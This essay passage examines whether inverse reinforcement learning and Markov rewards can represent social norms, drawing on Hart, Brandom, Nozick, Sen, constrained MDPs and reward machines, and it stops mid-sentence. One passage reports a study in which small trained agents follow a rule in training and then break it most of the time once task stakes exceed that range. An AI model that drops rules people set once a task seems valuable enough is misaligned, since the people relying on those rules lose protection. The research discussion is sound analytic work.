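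Brandom holds that norms come from what people treat as correct or incorrect, and that nobody can describe this treatment fully without using normative terms. He uses the idea of a social norm to explain what words mean. *Making It Explicit* presents the argument in its first chapter, which *Brandom on the sources of normativity* ranks among the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. The objection to regularity theories needs only the fact that any behavior fits many patterns, so it does not depend on the rest of his project.

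### Criticism is behavior too

The practical reply to Hart and Brandom is that anyone can observe how a community reacts. In the café where people are furious about queue-jumping, they glare at those who push in and send them to the back, and some offenders apologize, while in the café where people have stopped caring, nobody reacts. An observer who records these reactions can tell a norm that people are breaking from one that has lapsed. In Hart's account of such a lapse, people first tolerate deviations they used to punish severely, and later stop noticing them. Some learning algorithms already use sanctions as data.

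This reply is largely right, but it changes the proposal. The critics objected to inferring a reward function from what a demonstrator does, whereas rebukes come from bystanders and are mostly verbal. Hart noted that the pressure behind a rule may go no further than verbal disapproval, so a learner that ignores what people say could miss that pressure altogether.

People can also criticize wrongly. Suppose a customer who has already been served goes back to the counter for a spoon, and a man tells her off for pushing in. When she explains, he apologizes. An observer who equated wrongdoing with getting told off would have recorded a violation. Adding apologies to the record helps, but people sometimes apologize out of fear when they have done nothing wrong. Brandom's objection therefore also applies to reactions, which fit many patterns and can be mistaken.

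He added that some sanctions are themselves normative. In his example, a community lets people enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. It might beat those who enter without one, which an observer could describe in purely physical terms. Or it might forbid them to attend a festival, which an observer could recognize as a punishment only by understanding another norm.

A whole community's behavior does not answer Kripke's sceptic either. Wright (1984) holds that the community ultimately does no better than a lone speaker in securing objective meaning. The community's reactions so far are finite, just as one person's sums are.

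### Which doubt an engineer has to answer

These arguments combine an epistemic claim and a constitutive one. The epistemic claim is that there is a fact about which norm people follow, but their conduct doesn't give an observer enough evidence to find it. For example, the principled customer and the cautious one differ, and watching them when they think nobody will notice could show how. The constitutive claim is that no fact about conduct amounts to following a norm, however much conduct the observer sees.

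Kripke's sceptic goes further. She grants that the speaker remembers everything and has access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behavior, but argues that none of these facts makes her mean addition by "plus". David Pears explained in *Man as the Measure*, in the London Review of Books, that on this view nothing ever fixed the speaker's meaning, so her trouble is not that she can't recall it with certainty. Hart's claim about what constitutes a rule is much more modest. He held that regular conduct alone is not a rule, but that a community has one when its members also take the right attitude to that conduct.

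An engineer can set aside Kripke's sceptical problem, because it affects every way of teaching a machine or a child. If the sceptic is right, nothing determines what anyone means by any word, including the words in the engineer's specification. Children nevertheless learn to add and to queue from a limited number of examples, and mostly agree with their teachers about new cases. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and tried to keep talk of meaning without the facts the sceptic demanded.

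The epistemic claim is the one an engineer has to answer. A robot that has learned to queue "unless the line has more than 12 people in it" will push in when the line is longer than that. Its designer needs a reason to expect it to generalize from examples as people would, and more demonstrations with short lines will not provide one.

Hart's modest claim also affects what the designer should build. A machine that predicted conduct and criticism perfectly would be like his observer at the traffic lights. It could operate among people without conflict, but its predictions would give it no reason to queue in a café where nobody notices pushing in. A designer who wants it to queue there has to make the inferred norm guide its actions regardless of the reaction it expects. The machine must also be able to represent a norm that most of the people it learns from are breaking.

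## How a prohibition differs from a large penalty

Critics of IRL also object that a norm rules an action out, whereas a reward function only attaches a penalty that a large enough gain could outweigh. In the café, a penalty would discourage a robot from pushing in, while a prohibition would remove pushing in from its available actions.

Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees, as reward does, but "right" and "wrong" do not. In an MDP, the nearest thing to a wrong action is one that the best policy leaves out. By that test, a customer who takes a slightly roundabout way to the counter and one who pushes into the queue both do wrong, and they differ only in how much reward they lose.

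### Side constraints

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of norms as limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that a person's rights are side constraints, which restrict what others may do to him whatever their goals. He contrasted this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize total rights violations, weighted by seriousness. That aim could justify punishing a man known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights, as LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* recounts. Nozick objected that the man is a separate person with only one life, and that he gets nothing in return for the sacrifice.

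A sheriff who treats rights as side constraints must not hand the man over. According to class notes from Pomona College, he faces no dilemma, because the constraint forbids him to kill but does not require him to prevent killings by others.

The obvious reply is to penalize an agent only for its own violations. The sheriff then loses reward for killing an innocent man and loses nothing for what the mob does. But the same trade-off can arise between an agent's own actions at different times. Suppose a delivery robot has a fault that will make it push into a queue at each of the next five steps, unless it reaches a technician first. It can reach her in time only by pushing into a queue now. With a penalty of 100 for each violation and a discount factor of 0.9, pushing in now costs 100. Refraining costs

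100 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) = 369.

An agent that maximizes reward therefore pushes in. A side constraint forbids it to do so, however many violations follow.

A smaller discount factor would reverse the robot's decision. At 0.5, the five later violations together count for 0.97 of a present one, and even an endless series would count for no more than one. But that discount factor would also make the café's customer push in, because she would care too little about the future to wait for her coffee.

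Some philosophers think Nozick made constraints too rigid. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accused him of sliding from the claim that constraints hold to some extent to the claim that they hold entirely. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint still binds when breaking it would avert a catastrophe. If constraints give way at some point, a finite penalty describes them better. In a single choice with known outcomes, a constraint that gives way to gains above 100 leads to the same choice as a penalty of 100.

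### The guest and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen found a different mismatch between norms and amounts. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes his example. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She takes nothing because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

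The guest's possible choices are to take nothing (x), take one apple (y) or take the other apple (z). She chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. No fixed scores for the three options produce this pattern, because the first choice requires x to score higher than y and the second requires y to score at least as high as x. Economists usually require that an option chosen from a large menu still be chosen when other options are removed, and the guest breaks that rule while behaving sensibly.

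Random mistakes do not explain her behavior either. In the noisy model, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their scores, so adding another option leaves those odds unchanged. Suppose that when apple y is the only one in the basket, 95 guests in 100 take nothing and 5 take the apple. When a second apple is added, 10 take nothing, 45 take apple y, and 45 take the other. The odds of taking nothing rather than apple y are 19 to 1 with one apple and 1 to 4.5 with two.

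*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an observer needs normative assumptions to infer what somebody wants, though Sen reached his conclusion without considering mistakes by the chooser.

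A Markov reward can easily represent the apples case because the number of apples is part of the state. Taking one from a full basket can earn a reward, while taking the last one incurs a penalty. In effect, the designer has redescribed the option from "taking an apple" to "taking the last apple". To do this, somebody has to know that the number of apples matters. A learner that treats every basket as a separate state will learn nothing from baskets of two and three apples about what to do with a basket of four.

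Bossert and Suzumura keep the norm out of the preferences. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that nobody may choose from that menu. For the guest, the list has one entry, the menu {x, y} with the option y. She picks what she likes best among the remaining options, and a single ranking, with an apple above taking nothing, explains both her choices. They also proved an exact test of whether some preference fits a person's choices under a given norm. If her choices elsewhere show that she likes an allowed option at least as much as every other allowed option on a menu, she must be willing to choose it from that menu.

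This test takes the norm as given. An observer who can also choose the norm can declare that every option the guest passed up was forbidden, and then any choices fit a guest who is indifferent between all the options. Separating norms from preferences therefore describes the guest better, but makes the inference harder unless the observer limits which norms are possible.

Sen gave another example, which can be explained without a norm. A man would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home because he has learned something about the house from the longer menu. Bossert and Suzumura explain his choice by distinguishing tea in a house presumed free of cocaine from tea in a house where people use it. An ordinary reward function can make the same distinction if the learner also models the man's beliefs.

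### Temptations larger than any on record

Suppose the observer has a record of people refusing gains of every size up to 60 rather than breaking a norm. Any penalty above 60 would explain all the refusals, and so would an absolute prohibition. If the observer settles on a penalty of 100, a machine that uses it will break the norm when somebody offers 150, for a net gain of 50. With a larger penalty, the machine would still break the norm if the gain were large enough.

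The noisy model does little to determine the size of the penalty. With a penalty P, the probability of refusing a gain of 60 is 1/(1 + exp(60 − P)). This is already 0.99995 when P is 70, so raising P to 1,000 barely improves the fit. The result therefore depends mostly on the learner's built-in preferences, and a preference for small rewards, like Ng and Russell's, leads to a penalty not far above 60.

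Lapses can be more informative than refusals. If people weigh the norm against the gain, they should lapse more often as the gain grows. A penalty of 64.6, for example, implies that about one person in 100 gives in when the gain is 60, and almost nobody when it is 50. People who don't weigh the gain might still slip occasionally through inattention, but at the same rate however large the gain is.

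Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, propose this comparison as a test for artificial agents: hold fixed what the rule protects, raise the value of the task, and see whether violations become more frequent. In their model an agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. One of the policies they study gives each objective a fixed weight and takes the task action with probability

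σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here u_T measures how much is at stake for the task, u_C measures how much is at stake for the rule, and the two θs are their weights. If θ_T is above zero, the probability of the task action approaches 1 as u_T grows, so a large enough task stake outweighs any rule. The designer can avoid this by setting θ_T to zero, but then the agent never takes the task action more than half the time, even where people nearly always want the task done.

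Brennan and colleagues give an example in which people never reward the task action once u_C reaches 2. Under the weights that best fit this environment, an agent facing a u_C of 2.5 breaks the rule more than half the time once u_T exceeds 3.4. They also trained small neural networks in this environment, with u_T never above 3. Networks trained to repeat whatever had earned them a reward followed the rule throughout that range. When u_T rose to 6, they broke it 69 or 83 percent of the time, depending on how much of their earlier experience the training reused. Networks trained to predict which action people would reward broke it only 8 or 9 percent of the time. The networks were tiny and learned directly from rewards rather than through IRL, but they show that an agent can follow a rule in every recorded case and still break it when u_T rises just beyond the recorded range.

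### Infinite penalties and slight risks

No gain can outweigh an infinite penalty, but any chance of incurring one, however small, is an infinite expected loss. A delivery robot with an infinite penalty for injuring a pedestrian can therefore never leave the depot, since every trip carries some risk. If staying in the depot is also risky, all the robot's options have an expected value of minus infinity, and it has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of injury to certain injury.

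Smith and Jackson (2006) point out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolute moral prohibitions face a similar problem. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. It is uncertain whether he is doing it on purpose, so it is unclear whether a prohibition on intentionally killing the innocent applies. The rule would forbid almost everything dangerous if any chance of innocence were enough to trigger it, and would almost never apply if innocence had to be certain.

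The natural compromise is a threshold, such as a rule that forbids shooting someone who has at least a 10 percent chance of being innocent. Suppose two skiers threaten two groups of people, and each skier independently has a 6 percent chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier when the shootings are considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 percent, so the rule forbids shooting both as a single course of action. A finite penalty avoids this problem because if shooting an innocent person carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 6 for shooting one skier and 12 for shooting both. Anyone who replaces penalties with prohibitions has to say how the prohibitions apply to risk.

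### Constrained MDPs and the price of a limit

Engineers often state limits on behavior in a constrained MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a cost c for each move and a limit d on the total. The agent has to

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value. If c is 1 for a violation and 0 for everything else, setting d to zero rules out violations altogether, and a small positive d tolerates a little risk. Since the limit applies to the total, both shots at the skiers would count against the same allowance. In return, whether the agent may take a particular risk depends on what other risks it is running.

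A limit on the total also differs from Nozick's side constraints. If d is 1, the faulty robot has to push into the queue now, because that one violation stays within the limit, while the five later ones would add up to 3.69.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to drop the constraint and maximize r − λc, where λ is a weight on the cost called a Lagrange multiplier. With the right λ, the best policy under the constraint is also a best policy for r − λc. This seems to vindicate IRL, since an agent that obeys a constraint behaves as if it faced a penalty of λ.

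The right λ, however, depends on how much the agent could gain by breaking the rule, which changes from one environment to another, while a rule against pushing in would need no adjustment. In the original café, any λ above 1.82 makes joining the line better than pushing in. If service is slower, and a customer in the line has only a one-in-ten chance of being served at each step, joining is worth 10 × 0.09/(1 − 0.81), or 4.74 instead of 8.18, and λ has to be above 5.26. If a robot keeps the penalty of 4.76 that it inferred in the original café, pushing in is worth 5.24 to it, more than joining. It will push in about 62 times in 100 under the noisy model, and every time if it always takes the best action.

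When the limit allows some violations, even the right λ does not single out the best policy. Suppose the café tolerates customers pushing in up to one time in five. The best policy within that limit is to push in exactly that often. A customer who maximizes r − λc always pushes in if λ is below 1.82 and never does if it is above. At 1.82 she is indifferent between the two actions, so pushing in one time in five scores no better than doing so always or never.

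Defenders of rewards can still point out that a large enough penalty reproduces a strict prohibition exactly. A coffee is worth 10, so nobody can gain more than 10 by pushing in, and a penalty above 10 keeps every customer in line however slow the service. More generally, if the reward for each step lies between r_min and r_max, a violation can never gain more than (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). A penalty larger than this has the same effect as deleting the action, on two conditions:

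- The agent always has some way to comply. The robot with the fault does not, so a larger penalty only gives it a stronger reason to commit one violation now in place of five later.
- The agent knows for certain which actions are violations. If an action only risks a violation, the penalty has to exceed the bound divided by the probability. A penalty large enough to deter every slight risk is hardly better than an infinite one.

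The designer also has to know the upper bound on gains. In a simulated café, the specification includes it, but a learner that has only watched people refuse gains of up to 60 cannot tell from their conduct how large its own future gains will be.

### Writing the norm into the outcome

Some moral philosophers think the contrast between limits and goals is superficial. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that we can count whatever matters about an action, according to a theory, as one of the action's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, then one bad consequence of breaking a promise is that the agent has broken one. Douglas Portmore defended the same procedure in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), and the paper's title gave the procedure its name. The resulting ranking of outcomes may differ from one agent to another, so the sheriff can rank an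 outcome in which he kills an innocent man below one in which a mob kills five.

The ranking can also depend on the time. To get Nozick's answer for the faulty robot, we rank its present violation as worse than any number of future ones. Tomorrow, the ranking has to change to make that day's violation the worst. A reward function with a fixed discount factor does not allow this, because it gives every later violation a fixed share of the weight of a present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a few later violations outweigh a present one.

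Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) shows that some moral theories can't be recast as consequentialist, provided that consequentialism means maximizing a single ranking of outcomes that is the same for every agent. No such ranking can represent a theory that gives different people different aims, or one whose verdicts are inconsistent across different sets of options. Nor can it represent moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong, because some option is always at least as good as the rest. Reward functions can't represent such dilemmas either. A finite MDP always has a best policy, so if following that policy counts as acting rightly, an agent can always avoid doing wrong.

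Even where it succeeds, consequentializing is of little use to a learner. Dreier and Portmore start from a moral theory and construct a ranking that agrees with it, whereas IRL has to infer the ranking from conduct. If the learner can describe outcomes in unlimited detail, any conduct maximizes some reward function. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, is an example. Which tasks a Markov reward can express is a separate question, and it mainly concerns norms that depend on history.

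### Rewards in several parts

A more practical defense is to learn several rewards instead of one. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that morality needs a separate reward function from the agent's other goals, because what serves an agent best is sometimes what it morally ought not to do. They add that even a separate moral reward has only one dimension. But people who weigh keeping a promise against saving a drowning child are considering two different kinds of reason.

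Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a system of this sort. The designer supplies the reward for the goal, and the program infers a second reward from human demonstrations assumed to comply with the norm. It then trains the agent on a weighted sum of the two, plus a bonus for randomizing. Peschl tested the system in a simulated burning warehouse, where the agent's goal was to spend as much time as possible on a particular tile. The agent could also rescue lost, wandering workers by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. Peschl provided ten demonstrations, which mostly headed for the workers and ignored the tile. With a weight of 0.1 on the inferred reward, the agent both rescued people and spent time on the tile.

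The experiment shows that a program can learn a norm from demonstrators who don't pursue the goal, which is useful because the designer can then combine the norm with other goals. But the norm was a duty to rescue, and a reward suits that kind of norm well because compliance is a matter of degree. Rescuing four workers is better than rescuing three. The experiment did not include a prohibition, or a goal valuable enough to draw the agent away from the workers.

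*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach further by representing each value as a separate component of the reward and learning how much weight each agent gives it. The two test cases are simulated firefighters and a choice of routes through a road network modeled on Shanghai's. The article is openly consequentialist about values, and its method makes sense where people share values but disagree about their importance. Once the weights are fixed, however, the components add up to a single number, as in Peschl's system, so a large enough gain in one value can again make up for a loss in any other.

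Another option is to switch between policies instead of adding rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik describe how Noothigattu and colleagues did this with the game Pac-Man, where eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. Their program used IRL to learn a policy that leaves ghosts alone from demonstrations of the desired behavior, and ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores as many points as possible. Another algorithm chose which policy to use at each step. Neither policy trades off points against sparing ghosts, but the ghosts are safe only if the algorithm switches to the policy that leaves them alone at the right moments.

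### How absolute people's norms are

Standard decision theory models choice using beliefs about the world and desires for outcomes. In *Following the Rules* (2008), the philosopher Joseph Heath argued that people also use principles, which apply directly to actions. In his model, an agent ranks her options both by how well they satisfy her desires and by how appropriate they are under the principles she accepts, and people differ in how much priority they give to the principles.

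An MDP can imitate much of this, because it can assign rewards to actions as well as to outcomes. The principled customer, who loses 4.76 whenever she pushes in, is roughly an agent of Heath's kind, while the cautious one has only desires about outcomes. They behaved identically in the café, so Heath's separation is useful mainly for prediction. If the price of coffee or the chance of getting caught changes, a learner that represents the principle separately from the desires can keep the principle fixed when it updates the model.

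Heath's model allows a strong desire to override a principle, and psychologists have asked whether people see their own values that way. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), studied values that people say they would not trade for anything. People who held such a value tended to regard a small violation as about as wrong as a large one, whereas a penalty added up over violations would make the large one worse.

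In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. They seemed to object to his weighing the money at all. A reward function scores what an agent does and where it ends up, so it leaves out how long the agent hesitated unless the designer counts deliberation as an action.

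But people are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), found that many people accepted trade-offs if the violation was small or unlikely enough, or after they had tried to think of counterexamples. Their resistance to trade-offs therefore falls between what a fixed penalty and an absolute ban would imply. Nearly all this evidence comes from asking people about hypothetical cases, and a learner restricted to conduct cannot ask.

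### When the ban is a mistake

A robot with an absolute ban on pushing in would wait its turn in the café even if it had come to fetch a defibrillator from behind the counter. Brennan and colleagues put a figure on such mistakes. Their model follows many copies of one agent, which repeatedly face the same situation. Each time, people reward either the task action or restraint, and only the copies that did what people rewarded carry on and multiply. After n encounters, in k of which people rewarded the task action, the agent takes that action with probability

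(1 + k)/(1 + β + n).

The number β acts like a count of imaginary encounters in which people rewarded restraint. A larger β makes the agent more reluctant at the start and slower to learn, and an infinite β amounts to a ban. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning socialization when people supply the rewards. It depends on how often people reward an action, not on how much the task is worth, so making the task more valuable doesn't make the agent more willing to act.

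The table covers 139 encounters. The two columns where the ban is right assume that people never want the task action. The middle column also assumes that a single violation by any of 100 copies ends the whole deployment. In the last column, people want the task action 5 percent of the time, and the deployment ends if they ever want it and none of the 100 copies provides it.

| | Expected violations per copy, ban right | Chance of surviving, ban right | Chance of surviving, ban wrong |
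|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | under 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | under 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Ban | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

A ban also withstands bad training. Suppose an agent with a β of 1 has met the situation 100 times among people who never wanted the task action, and then moves to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. The agent is more likely than not to commit its first violation within 12 encounters there, and after 100 it takes the task action at least half the time. An agent with a ban does not change its behavior, which is an advantage only if the ban was right.

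The figures for a mistaken ban depend on the harsh assumption that copies disappear at once when they refuse a task people wanted. Brennan and colleagues show that if some of those copies survive, always refusing can be the best policy even when people occasionally want the task done. An agent can then follow the rule strictly while its estimate of how often people want an exception stays below a threshold, and drop the rule if the estimate rises above it. They recommend strong priors or outright bans where people agree on the right conduct and violations are costly, and learning where opinion is uncertain or may change. They also warn that their agent learns whatever its environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value.

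## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

A customer stands at the café's counter with four dollars. If the barista lent her four dollars yesterday, she owes him the money. Otherwise, she may keep it. Suppose the state records only where she is and how much money she has. A Markov reward then cannot depend on yesterday's loan, so it is the same in both cases. A reward large enough to make her repay the loan also makes her hand over her money when she owes nothing.

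Promises and consent raise the same problem. Whether Carla does wrong by giving her spare ticket to Ann depends on whether she promised it to Bob last week. Whether a nurse may wash a patient depends on what the patient last said about it. So two people can take the same action in the same state, yet only one of them breaks a norm.

### One best action for each state

A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state. In a finite MDP with a Markov reward and a discount factor below 1, some stationary deterministic policy earns at least as much reward as any other policy, including policies that depend on the whole past. Arnold and colleagues base their argument about history on this theorem and cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook for the proof.

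The theorem holds because, once the agent is in a given state, its past changes neither the rewards still to come nor the chances of getting them. Let V(s) be the largest return that an agent can expect from state s onward. Then

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where T gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over the next states s′. Nothing in the equation refers to earlier steps, so an action that attains the maximum on the agent's first visit to s attains it on every later visit. An agent that picks one such action for each state and keeps to it loses nothing.

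When two actions have equal value, the agent can alternate between them without loss, but it can also take the same one every time. No Markov reward makes alternating strictly better than every stationary policy.

### A hallway between two rooms

Arnold and colleagues give an example with three states and two norms, where the facts p, q, r and s may hold in any state. If p holds, the first norm requires q in the next state and r in the one after that. If s holds, the second norm requires q in the next state and forbids r in the one after that.

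The states are easier to picture as two rooms joined by a hallway, where p holds in the first room, q in the hallway, and both r and s in the second room. A night watchman who obeys the norms always leaves the hallway for the room he did not just come from. So he alternates between two actions in the hallway, although the state is the same each time.

For any reward that IRL infers from the watchman's rounds, some optimal policy always turns the same way in the hallway. That policy would turn the wrong way on half of his visits there. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it also fails half the time on average.

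A robot that makes its own rounds and always turns the same way does even worse. If it always turns towards the second room, it is right on its first visit to the hallway and wrong on every later one, because it then always arrives from the second room. If it always turns towards the first room, it is never right. If it turns towards the second room with probability x, its long-run share of wrong turns is x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest when x is one half.

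### A care robot that loses track of consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the argument in a simulation of consent. At each step, a robot either gives a patient care or does not. Also at each step, the patient signals consent with probability 0.1 or withdraws it with probability 0.1, never both. She doesn't change her mind without a signal. The robot must give care if her last signal was consent, and must not give it otherwise.

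The state consists of three facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, and whether the patient is now signaling consent or withdrawing it. She cannot do both at once, so there are six possible states. The state does not include whether the patient currently consents, which is what the norm depends on. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. An IRL program inferred a reward from them, treating each of the six states as a separate feature, and the resulting policy then ran for another 30 sequences of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 percent of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

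Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the stationary policies that Markov rewards produce, but this explanation does not quite fit their experiment. The state includes the robot's last action, which can serve as a memory. The policy "obey a signal if there is one, and otherwise repeat the last action" is therefore stationary and deterministic, and it follows the norm perfectly from the first signal onward. A Markov reward of 1 for every action that fits this rule would make the policy optimal.

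The program could not find such a reward because it assigned numbers only to states. In this simulation, the robot's action affects only whether the next state counts as "care given", so if giving care is the better choice in one state, it is better in all of them. Barring ties, the best policy for any such reward is to always give care or never give it. Either policy is wrong about half the time, because the patient is equally likely to give and to withdraw consent.

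The last action is an unreliable record, though, because a robot that relies on it and makes one mistake will repeat that mistake until the next signal, which takes five steps on average. If the state did not include the last action, the theorem would apply in full. The robot could still obey each signal when it came, but it could not tell one step without a signal from another. Four steps in five have no signal, and it would be wrong in half of those, or about 40 percent of all steps.

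### "Add it to the state"

Defenders of IRL can reply that the designer could record whether the patient currently consents. This method, called state augmentation, adds a record of relevant past events to the state. Adding one yes-or-no fact turns the robot's six states into twelve, and the right action then depends only on the current state. The same method works for the watchman if the designer splits the hallway into two states, one for each room he may have come from.

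Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this would work, but object that the designer doesn't know in advance what to record, and the learner doesn't have that information either. They consider three ways around the problem.

A designer might foresee every past fact that a norm depends on and include it in the model. This does not always require knowing the norm already. For example, a designer can record a patient's consent without knowing whether it lapses overnight or whether a relative can give it on the patient's behalf. Payments, promises and permissions matter to so many norms that any sensible designer would include them. The objection that knowing which parts of the past matter is almost the same as knowing the norm has more force for unfamiliar customs, which may depend on who greeted whom first or who paid last time. A long list of facts also makes the model much larger, since 20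 yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by about a million.

The designer might instead store the agent's entire history. But as Kasenberg and colleagues point out, the agent then never enters the same state twice, and nothing it learns in one state carries over to another unless something groups similar histories together. Storing only recent history is not much better. The patient's last ten steps allow 59,049 sequences of signals and silences, and about 11 percent of the time they don't include her last signal. Storing only whether she currently consents would be enough.

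The learner might instead work out what to record as it goes along. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this could work, and say their own method does it by inferring norms as formulas of temporal logic. They add that a neural network with an internal memory might do it too, but would be harder to interpret. Their conclusion therefore applies only to IRL with a fixed state. They also acknowledge that their method needs someone to supply basic facts, such as "the patient is signaling consent".

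### Giving the reward a memory

Reward machines add memory to the reward function, so the reward can depend on earlier events. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) defines a reward machine as a finite set of nodes with rules for moving between them. At each step, the current node and a label describing the new state determine the reward and the next node.

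A reward machine for the care robot needs two nodes, "consent" and "no consent", and the patient's signals move it between them. The reward is 1 for care at the first node and 1 for leaving the patient alone at the second. The robot then acts in a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s, u) of an original state and a node. Under action a, the probability of reaching (s′, u′) from (s, u) is T(s′|s, a) if the label of s′ moves the machine from u to u′, and zero otherwise. The reward is Markov in this larger MDP, so some stationary policy is optimal. In terms of the original states, that policy can depend on the past.

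A machine can also track debts. One with 21 nodes can count up to 20 unpaid coffees, but no finite machine can count without limit.

Learning a reward machine is easier when the learner can see the rewards, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), where the rewards may be random. Someone watching a demonstrator sees only conduct, so Shehab and colleagues look for pairs of histories that end in the same state but lead the demonstrator to act differently. The two histories in each pair must have brought the machine to different nodes. A logic solver then searches for the machine with the fewest nodes that meets this condition for every pair, and IRL infers its rewards.

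They proved that if the environment has n states and the true machine has at most k nodes, knowing how the demonstrator acts after every history of up to nk² steps is enough to recover the machine. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. There are at most nk² combinations of a state and two nodes, so any longer history passes through some combination twice, and cutting out the loop does not change where the history ends. For the care robot, the bound is 6 × 2², or 24 steps. The bound is often larger than necessary. In a task that required patrolling four rooms in order, it was 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough.

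The method finds a machine that produces the same conduct as the true one, but it may be a different machine. Shehab and colleagues show this with a robot that has to stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. The robot acts at random after it either finishes or passes through the forbidden arrangement, so an observer can't tell from its later conduct which of the two happened. The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit when it could use up to four nodes, but only one, apart from renamings, when it was limited to three. That machine used a single node for both success and violation.

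That machine can still steer the robot away from the forbidden arrangement, but it doesn't record whether a breach has occurred. Many norms require this record, because someone who breaks a promise may owe an apology or compensation. If the demonstrator had tried to make amends, histories with and without a breach would have led to different conduct, and the solver would have had to distinguish them.

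In that study the designer still supplied the labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed this requirement. In one test, a robot in a warehouse of 16 cells travelled back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. From the demonstrator's policy after histories of up to nine steps, the program recovered both the reward machine and the grouping of the cells, without any hint of which cells mattered. This largely answers the objection that only someone who already knows the norm can know what to record.

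The method is still far from learning people's norms. It needs to know how likely the demonstrator is to take each action after each history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. A patrol task on another 16-cell grid produced 414 million distinguishing pairs at nine steps, taking up about 25 gigabytes. The program needed only about 290,000 pairs when it chose which histories to ask about, but this requires a demonstrator who can answer such questions. Relevant events must also appear in the state at some point. If Carla promised her ticket to Bob by telephone and the learner has no record of the call, no machine can take the promise into account.

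### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

How often a Markov reward falls short depends on what it has to do. If it only has to produce a given stationary deterministic policy, some Markov reward always works. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 to every action the policy would take and −1 to every other action, much like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations.

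In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in certain environments. A set of acceptable policies is the closest of the three to a norm because, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, it sorts ways of acting into just two classes, good and bad.

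"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. The state is only the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others, because the right move depends on which direction the agent chose at the start, and the state doesn't include that.

Another of their examples has the same structure as a common rule about free samples. A café puts out two trays, and each customer may take one sample in all. She can take it from the first tray or the second, or take none. The state records only which tray she is at. To make all three policies optimal, a reward function must make taking and not taking equally good at each tray. But then taking a sample from both trays, which the rule forbids, is optimal too.

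Abel and colleagues also considered a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. A small penalty for each sample meets this standard, but a customer who maximizes that reward never takes the one sample the rule allows her.

In experiments with small, randomly generated tasks, Abel and colleagues found, under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks that no reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a reward expressing a given task in a given environment, or shows that none exists. But they proved that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

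Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, required a reward to put every policy in the right order. They defend this strict standard on the ground that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. They examined three classes of task:

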